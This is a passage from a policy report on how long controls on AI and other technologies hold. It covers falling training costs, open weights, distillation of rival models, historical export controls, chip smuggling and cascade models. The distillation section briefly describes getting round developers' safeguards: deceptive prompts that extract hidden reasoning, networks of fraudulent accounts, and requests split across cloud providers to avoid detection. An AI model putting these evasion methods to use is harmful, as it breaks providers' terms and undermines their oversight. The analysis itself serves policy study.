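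Secrecy about methods can delay reproduction for longer by slowing the fall in its cost. If outsiders benefited only from better chips, whose performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, a hundredfold fall in cost would take over 13 years instead of four. In practice, the cost would fall faster because outsiders would make some of the same discoveries themselves and engineers who changed employers would bring others. Pilz and colleagues observe that the leading companies had become reluctant to publish their methods by 2023. OpenAI gave details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4.

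The evidence for a threefold annual decline in cost is fairly good. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or fell 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the gain from better chips gives about 3.6. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2019, gives only about 2.4 after the same adjustment. Prices have fallen at similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed it could match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of 3.2-fold a year.

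A sixfold annual decline in cost is possible but at the high end. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. Together with better chips, that makes the cost fall fourfold a year, with a range from 2.6 to 7.5. The outsider with $1 million could then have to wait anywhere from 2.3 to 4.8 years.

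These estimates all stop at 2023 or earlier and cover only the cost of one training run, leaving out failed experiments, data and salaries. Pilz and colleagues stress that a large run also needs talented engineers. The average may also overstate the gains for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help mainly at large scale. If so, the individual with $10,000 will wait longer than the table suggests, but a well-funded rival company will not.

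### When enforcement falls behind

A cheaper capability is a problem for a control only if somebody wants it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in August, models this. Each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, and the authorities have to stop a growing number whom they aren't prepared to let have it. A control can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the rules or breaks in.

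In this model, a measure that raises costs deters actors who value a capability at only a little more than it costs. If the capability costs $5 million and a control doubles that, an organisation that values it at $7 million will give up, but one that values it at $50 million will still pay. Higher prices are therefore least likely to deter the most determined actors, who are often the ones a government fears most.

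A hypothetical example shows how the cost of monitoring can outgrow an agency's budget. Suppose ten actors want a capability this year, their number triples annually as the capability gets cheaper, and watching each one costs $1 million a year. An agency with an annual budget of $90 million can keep up for two years. Doubling either its budget or the cost of the capability would add another 7.6 months. But if the total cost of watching grew only with the square root of the number of actors, the original budget would last for four years. The cost of enforcing rules that a few cloud companies apply to all their customers might grow somewhat like this, because one check can cover thousands of people.

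Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. The report finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The agency in the invented example would likewise survive if the cost stopped falling or if few new actors wanted the capability at any price. Demand matters here, as it does in Kemp's account of the bomb, but low demand is harder to rely on because a government can negotiate with a few dozen states about why they want a weapon, but not with every criminal who might want a hacking tool.

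Sytsma expects export controls and similar measures to delay the spread of models for a limited time, and would use that time to secure the other inputs an attacker needs. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models become common.

### When somebody publishes the weights

The cost table applies to outsiders who train their own models. Most can instead wait for one rich company to catch up with the leader and publish its model's weights. If training costs fall threefold a year, a company with half the leader's budget needs under eight months to catch up. If it then releases the model, the individual with $10,000 also has it, more than seven years earlier than in the table. As with leaks and theft, how long access stays controlled depends on the fastest route to the model.

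The research institute Epoch AI found in 2024 that the best open AI models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of around three months on an index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to eight months. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and different definitions of catching up.

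A short lag on benchmarks may exaggerate how close open models are to the leading ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a model that answers isolated questions well may still fail at a long task such as a multi-step intrusion. Leading companies have also begun to withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. None of the three estimates covers the restricted models of 2026, so the actual lag could be longer.

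The lag also depends on decisions by a small number of companies. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use in 2023, and Chinese developers have since released the weights of many other models. If they all stopped, most outsiders would again have to wait for training costs to fall. A government can influence its own companies' decisions, but it has much less influence over companies in a rival country.

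### Learning from another model's answers

A follower can also catch up sooner through distillation, in which a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. This falls somewhere between theft and independent reproduction. The follower never obtains the leader's weights and still has to train its own model, but it gets some of its training material by breaking the leader's terms of service.

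*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed account of the practice and argues for stronger countermeasures. It describes four things a follower can get from a stronger model: training examples, step-by-step reasoning, cleaned-up versions of existing training data, and grades for the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. Grading matters more as tasks become more complex, because the results are harder to check. For example, it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

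Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In one case, a network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI has made similar accusations, and Google has described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without naming those responsible. In April 2026 the White House's science office said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

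These claims come largely from companies that compete with the accused and hold the records. Still, it is easier to establish that someone sent the prompts than how much they helped. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be about eight to 21 times as large. Lambert's estimate also depends on exchanges averaging around 10,000 tokens or more. If the average were 1,000, the three accused companies together would have collected 16 billion tokens, and a third of that is slightly less than the R1 figure.

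The think tank argues that these firms are competent and face fierce competition at home, so distilling would be a remarkable mistake if it did not help them. That suggests some benefit, but the data may be so cheap that even a small gain would justify collecting it. Epoch AI found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks in its limited measurements of publicly available distilled models. Some Chinese researchers have also said that their industry relies on shortcuts.

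Measuring the effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. That could be because programming skill is easy to distil, or because Chinese companies chose to work on what customers pay for. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much with much confidence.

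The leading developers are finding it hard to stop distillation. They hide their models' full reasoning, but users can sometimes extract it with deceptive prompts. A customer can also spread requests across OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon so that each sees only part of the campaign, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts with the companies that made the models. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model on answers from American models and released its weights, others can distil from that model without an account at an American company.

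Withholding a model altogether prevents rivals from training on its answers. Offering it only to selected organisations gives partial protection. Someone with a borrowed login might use it for weeks without being noticed, as the Mythos group reportedly did, but millions of exchanges from one customer should be much easier to spot. Monitoring customers will not slow a rival that relies on its own research, because it never sends the developer a prompt.

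## Controls that held and controls that failed

Outsiders can reproduce most technologies in time, but some controls have delayed them for generations and others hardly at all. The table compares controls on nuclear weapons, the smallpox virus, British textile machines and the artisans who understood them, American encryption software in the 1990s, and today's advanced computer chips. A control counts as holding for as long as the people it targets lack an adequate substitute.

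| Control | Bottleneck | Suppliers | Visibility of a violation | Demand | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | One state in 1945, about two dozen potential ones now | High for reactors and early enrichment plants, low for centrifuges | Weak in most states, intense in a few | Four years against the Soviet Union, over 80 against most states | Still in force, with nine nuclear states |
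| Smallpox virus | Samples of the virus | Two declared laboratories | Very low | Almost none | About 40 years without a known outbreak | Still in force, but scientists have rebuilt a related virus |
| British textile machines | Skilled workers and machine builders | Many workshops in one country | Low | Strong | 16 years for cotton spinning | Parliament repealed the bans in 1824 and 1843 |
| Strong encryption | None | Any competent programmer | Almost none | Strong and growing | Hardly at all against determined users, about a decade in everyday software | The US government relaxed the rules in 2000 |
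| Advanced chips | Chip factories and the machines inside them | One maker of the most advanced machines, a few chip makers | Low for a single server, high for a large data centre | Very strong | Four years so far, with heavy smuggling | Still in force, with frequent changes |

The strength of demand for a technology was a better guide to whether controls held than the number of suppliers. Britain was almost the only source of modern textile machines and still lost control of cotton spinning within 16 years, whereas about two dozen states could probably build nuclear weapons and only nine have them. In both clear failures, textile machines and encryption, demand was strong and violations were very hard to detect.

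Both also ended when a government gave up its own rule. British machine builders and American software companies complained that they were losing sales while foreigners got the goods anyway. The argument against lasting control leaves out the possibility that the people who run a control will end it because they no longer think it is worth keeping, even if nobody has leaked, stolen or reproduced anything. The chance of repeal adds to the control's total hazard rate.

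Five cases are too few to establish which feature matters most. Strong demand and low visibility occur together in both failures, so either could be the main cause. These cases are also famous, and controls that work, such as well-kept secrets, are harder to find than controls that fail. For example, few histories cover the methods for casting jet-engine turbine blades, which the leading makers have guarded for decades. Three of the five controls are still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last.

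### Smallpox

Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. In the 1970s, dozens of laboratories kept samples of the virus. In 1978 it escaped from one of them, at the University of Birmingham in England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. Her death helped persuade other laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since the mid-1980s, only two laboratories have held declared stocks, one in the United States and one in Russia.

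In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in at least two of them could still grow. The United States had therefore spent about thirty years unknowingly breaking the rule that limits which laboratories may keep the virus.

The Soviet Union seems to have deliberately broken the controls on smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, said after he moved to the United States in 1992 that the programme had produced smallpox by the ton. Foreign governments learned of this mainly from defectors, because no inspectors were checking.

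Access control thus failed in the strictest sense, but there has been no known outbreak since 1978, probably in part because so few people want the virus. It has no commercial use, making the vaccine does not require it, and a government that released it could not be sure of keeping it from its own population. Even so, a single group that wanted it could do enormous harm, so low demand is reassuring only if it stays close to zero.

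This control is also weakening. In 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without having a sample of it. Guarding the two smallpox stocks does nothing to stop someone who can make the virus without a sample. The control now depends partly on the skill such work requires and on whether companies that sell DNA check what their customers order.

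### Textile machines and encryption

The British Parliament banned recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers in 1718 and exporting cotton machinery in 1774. An artisan who stayed abroad for six months after an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject.

Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789 without any drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought American-made spinning machines, but they didn't work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 the machines were spinning cotton. Slater's experience was enough to get them working, whereas Khan's customers had plans and parts but lacked experienced people.

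Customs officers could search a ship for machines, although smugglers made this difficult by sending the parts separately, but they had no way to find technical knowledge that a passenger had memorized. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the European continent by 1825. David Jeremy, who studied the enforcement of these laws in *Damming the Flood* (1977), judged them largely ineffective. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 but kept a licensing system for machines until 1843. By then machine builders were arguing that the ban encouraged foreigners to set up their own machine industries, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep it because it hindered their competitors.

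The bans may still have delayed some foreign mills or made them more expensive. Their effect is hard to separate from that of Britain's war with France, which lasted over twenty years and also disrupted trade.

American encryption controls applied to a product that was even easier to move. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to prosecute him and dropped the case in 1996. The rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code in books, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer.

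Software companies had more to lose than Zimmermann and mostly obeyed. For most of the decade, they could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke such a key in eight days with about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of combinations, so breaking a 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, would have taken about seven trillion trillion years at the same speed.

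While the United States restricted exports of encryption, foreign companies sold their own. In 1999 a survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, after years of lobbying by American companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors.

Whether the export rules on encryption failed depends on whom they were meant to stop. Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it by 1991, but most people use whatever comes with their software. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau argue in *Privacy on the Line* (1998) that the rules slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. That may have been quite valuable to intelligence agencies that wanted to read ordinary traffic. But if the rules were meant to stop terrorists or foreign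 governments, they failed to restrain those groups while restraining almost everyone else. The rules also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old, weak export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### Why chips are harder to get than software

Demand for advanced AI chips is at least as strong as demand for encryption was, but few companies can make them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia.

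The United States began restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls and changes the rules often. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), for example, extended the controls to more equipment.

The manufacturing bottleneck has held fairly well so far. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that the United States will produce AI computing power equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. Feith adds that Huawei's newest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

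In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of China's potential. It expects SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, to be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of processors a year. But AI processors also need very fast memory beside them, and the United States restricts that memory too. A memory shortage could leave China with few finished chips even if it makes plenty of processors.

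China is also trying to build the machine it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, helped by former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. Skilled people can take what they know to a new employer, as Slater did, but this machine also needs mirrors, lasers and other parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers.

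### Smuggled and rented chips

Finished chips are much easier to move than the machines that make them. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that the chips smuggled in through 2025 had the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

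These estimates extrapolate from known cases. The indictments and press reports that Epoch AI collected account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the bottom of its range is right only if hardly any smuggling went unnoticed. Trade statistics also suggest substantial smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

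The smuggling methods are fairly simple. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an indictment against the owner of a small computer company. Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence, and then had freight companies send them on to China. In one order, he allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for $7.6 million. At that price and eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, little more than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

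Cases like this come to light slowly. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that the alleged shipments began in 2023, about three years before the arrest. It also reports that in March 2026 prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server company Super Micro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 74 servers that allegedly reached China and 56 that the authorities seized first. Officials thus stopped 43% of the servers in that case, but nobody knows how many schemes they missed.

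The control still has some effect despite large-scale smuggling, because buyers need many chips. One copy of the encryption program PGP could be duplicated for everyone who wanted it, whereas a smuggled server can't be duplicated and will be out of date in a few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise it to roughly 8%. That is enough to train advanced models, but companies with so little computing power have to run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

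Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips without importing them, and border checks cannot stop this because only data crosses the border. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, made by counting chips, with one of 2.8 million, made by counting what Chinese users do with them. The first estimate includes computing rented from Western cloud companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that remote access would provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

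### Who changes the chip rules, and why

In 2025 and 2026 the US government changed the chip controls repeatedly, sometimes to close a gap and sometimes to make a deal. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's licensing requirements for chip sales around the world. Quartz (2026) reports that this left it unclear whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that they did, under a requirement that had applied since 2023. Even then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not require legitimate data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

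China used a bottleneck of its own to weaken another rule, a form of retaliation for which Britain's rivals had no comparable means in 1774. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, announced export controls on them in October. Both governments then backed down, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the American rule until 9 November 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the exchange.

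In December 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best, and took 25% of the price as a duty. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had begun to worry that a total ban was speeding up China's own chip industry. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It capped each product's sales to China and Macau at half of its American sales and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first.

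Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H200, although it was better than anything they could get at home. Montgomery points out that a seller can gain leverage by making its customers dependent, and the Chinese government presumably had that danger in mind. It also wanted orders for its own chip makers. Beijing's discouragement reduced demand more effectively than the export control had.

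In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to rented chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the exporter knows. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced controls on model weights.

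It is uncertain how strictly officials will apply the new rule. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports a dispute within the government over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The article also mentions Senate bills that would force the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling equipment to Chinese chip makers, which suggests that the few suppliers of this equipment do not fully agree on the limits.

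Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the chip controls "a cautionary tale". They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions, and that the controls pushed China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient industry. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

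That figure shows that many developers like cheap models, but it is weak evidence about capability. A narrowing gap between models also doesn't prove that the chip controls failed, since published methods and distillation help followers catch up, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, enforcement was poor, but the chips mattered, because companies with a self-sufficient chip industry would not have needed them.

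### Forecasts of nuclear spread

For decades most forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread much as other technologies did. Carl Robichaud, who helps run nuclear-security grants at Longview Philanthropy, recounts their predictions in an essay for Asterisk magazine. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country physically able to build atomic weapons had so far done so. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The next month President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s.

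China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. The other four countries on McNamara's list never built any, so the list was half right in the long run. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired them since.

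Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that now keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, which is close to Kennedy's figure. The forecasters were therefore roughly right about how many countries would be able to build a bomb, but wrong about how many would build one. Their alarm may have helped keep that number down by giving governments a reason to act.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first. France, China and several other states with active weapons programmes declined to join, and inspectors could visit only the sites that members declared. Membership grew from 46 to 91 countries by the treaty's second conference in 1975, and exporters began to agree on which equipment needed safeguards. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear weapons. It also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s not to build them, and the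 Soviet Union kept its own allies from doing so.

Governments used force as well. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and saboteurs damaged Iran's centrifuges. The attack on Iraq may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

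### Four explanations and what they predict for AI

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. One explanation is that the material is scarce and the plants that make it are easy to spot. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that these two conditions kept the odds of an undetected programme low for much of the period since the Cold War. Early detection gives other governments time to intervene, so inspectors do not have to block a programme physically.

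The centrifuge makes this explanation less convincing for recent decades. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) calculate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a restaurant, compared with 10,000 for the older gaseous-diffusion plants. They conclude that heat-sensing cameras cannot distinguish such a plant from other buildings and that the traces of gas it releases cannot be detected more than a few kilometres away. This is hard to reconcile with the view that analysts found North Korea's secret plant by its heat, unless they already knew where to look.

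If scarce material and detection explain why some controls held and others failed, a cheap digital technology should spread quickly, because copying a file uses no scarce material and leaves nothing for a satellite to see. Large data centres should be easier to detect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, nearly forty times as much as the small centrifuge plant that Union Carbide described in 1960. On this explanation, controls on developing frontier AI could hold for some time while controls on existing models fail.

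Weak demand is another explanation. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that few leaders have the mixture of fear and national pride that makes them want the bomb enough to build it. Kemp also explains restraint by weak motives, though he emphasises security and foreign ties. Sweden, for instance, gave up an advanced programme. Argentina and Brazil stopped short of building a bomb as their rivalry eased, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

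But demand for nuclear weapons was weak partly because of controls. South Korea had a strong motive to build a bomb until the United States threatened their alliance, and treaties and sanctions gave other governments more to lose by building one. So even if states stopped because they no longer wanted a bomb, they might not have stopped without that pressure.

A technology that many people want would lose this protection. Very few people want to use AI to attack a power grid, but a great many want a model that writes good software, and the same model may do both. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after the order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised that customers could run it anywhere. The US government later reversed the order. Z.ai's advertising shows how quickly companies will compete for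 customers whom a control has shut out, though it doesn't prove that the model was an adequate substitute.

Hymans argues instead in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that many governments that wanted the bomb ran their programmes badly. He found that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average and later ones about 17, and he blames the delays on rulers who interfered with their scientists. Montgomery notes that most personal dictatorships seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. But export controls also became much stricter in the 1970s, so the longer delays may reflect both bad management and better controls.

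Poor management would do little to slow the use of a leaked model, because running a model takes far less organisation than building a bomb. Training a frontier model does take a capable organisation, which several Chinese companies have already shown they have. If this explanation is right, badly run states would face delays in building their own models, but not in using downloaded ones.

Montgomery's own explanation is quasi-homeostasis, in which countermeasures grow with the threat. He adds that disarmament has made as little progress as proliferation. If AI creates new ways to build nuclear weapons, he expects governments to improve monitoring and controls in response.

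Allison and Herzog doubt that the pattern will hold. The technologies that slowed earlier programmes were complicated, single-purpose machines, whereas companies already have commercial reasons to make AI good at science and to train people to use it. They compare this to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who formed the core of its military drone operations. They also argue that detection improves in bursts after a crisis, while the technologies that help a secret programme improve continuously.

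They illustrate the race by giving detection a starting score of 50 and concealment a score of 20. If concealment doubled every two years and detection did not improve, concealment would catch up in about 2.6 years. They acknowledge that the scores are illustrative, so the result doesn't predict when concealment might catch up. It shows why the speed of the response matters as much as its eventual strength.

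The chip controls partly fit Montgomery's pattern. American officials responded to Chinese subsidiaries and rented chips with new guidance and rules, but relaxed other restrictions for the sake of trade. They were also slow to respond. The first chip controls date from October 2022, and the rule on remote access came four years later. If the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $100 million when the gap opened would cost about $1.2 million by the time the government tried to close it.

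## How a small failure can have large consequences

A technology can get out through leaks, theft or reproduction. The fourth premise of the argument against lasting control is that a single failure can then be enough to cause great harm. This is obvious for nuclear weapons, since one bomb can destroy a city. With most other technologies, the harm has to grow from a small beginning, and people often confuse two ways this can happen.

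One leaked copy can lead to many more, as happened with LLaMA's weights. A failure can also spread through a connected system, as when a broken power line overloads the lines around it. Such a cascade ends when no connected parts are left to fail, and engineers can usually repair the damage. A leaked copy does no harm until somebody uses it, but it can't be taken out of circulation.

### The arithmetic of cascades

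The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, in which each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then causes an average of R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, each round is larger on average than the one before, and the cascade can spread through the whole system.

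Even when each failure causes more than one further failure on average (R > 1), a cascade may die out early by luck. Let q be the chance that it does. The cascade dies out only if every failure that the first one causes starts a cascade that also dies out. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the usual model for independent chance events, then q = e^(−R(1−q)). For R = 1.5, q is about 0.42, which leaves a 58% chance that the cascade keeps spreading.

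| R | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Average total number of failures | Chance of spreading through a very large system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 33% | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | 22% | No limit | 58% |

Cascades vary widely in size. At R = 0.99, about half end after one or two failures, but a few very large ones raise the average to 100 failures. Someone who has seen only a few failures could therefore easily mistake a dangerous system for a safe one. Small improvements also matter a great deal near the critical value, since lowering R from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the average from 100 failures to 10.

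Diseases spread in a similar way. In a population without immunity, each smallpox patient typically infected three to six other people. When the virus escaped from the Birmingham laboratory in 1978, health officials traced and vaccinated hundreds of contacts and quarantined the closest ones. Janet Parker, the photographer who died, infected only her mother, who survived. The escape did not start an epidemic because officials could quickly bring the average number of people each patient infected below one.

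### Networks that look stable until they collapse

A branching process ignores how the parts of a system are connected. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each part a random set of neighbours and assumed that a part fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. He meant the model to cover people who copy one another's choices as well as breakdowns in infrastructure.

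In one set of simulations, a node failed once at least 18% of its neighbours had failed. A node with five neighbours therefore fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but a node with six survives a single failure, because one in six is about 17%. A single failure can spread far only if enough of the vulnerable nodes, those with five neighbours or fewer, are linked to one another. Watts's condition for this amounts to R = 1 in a branching process that runs through the vulnerable nodes. By his formula, R is about 1.9 when nodes have three neighbours on average. It falls to 0.34 when they have eight, because most nodes then have too many neighbours for one failure to bring them down. A very sparse network is also safe from large cascades, because it consists of separate pieces. Large cascades therefore occur only at intermediate levels of connection, as *Threshold Cascade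 Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* also explains.

Near the upper end of this range, large cascades become rare but enormous. In one simulation with 1,000 nodes and an average of 6.14 neighbours, Watts found one large cascade in 1,000 trials, and it spread through the entire network. Someone who had seen only the other 999 trials could have correctly judged that a large cascade was unlikely, but could not have predicted its size.

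Extra links protect a node only if it can tolerate the loss of one neighbour. In an epidemic, one infected contact can be enough to infect a node, so more links make spreading easier. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) draws this contrast between the two kinds of model. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, behaves like a disease in this respect.

Networks can also depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks in which every node has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second stop working, which cuts off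 more nodes there. The partners of those nodes in the first network then fail too, and so on.

If nodes have k links on average, a single random network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes remain. The interdependent pair needs more than 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes, and the pair after losing about 39%. The single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as nodes are lost. In the pair, 31% of the nodes still work at the critical point, but a slightly larger initial loss leaves none working.

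Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which help a single network withstand random failures, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node fails.

### Normal accidents and the fragile world hypothesis

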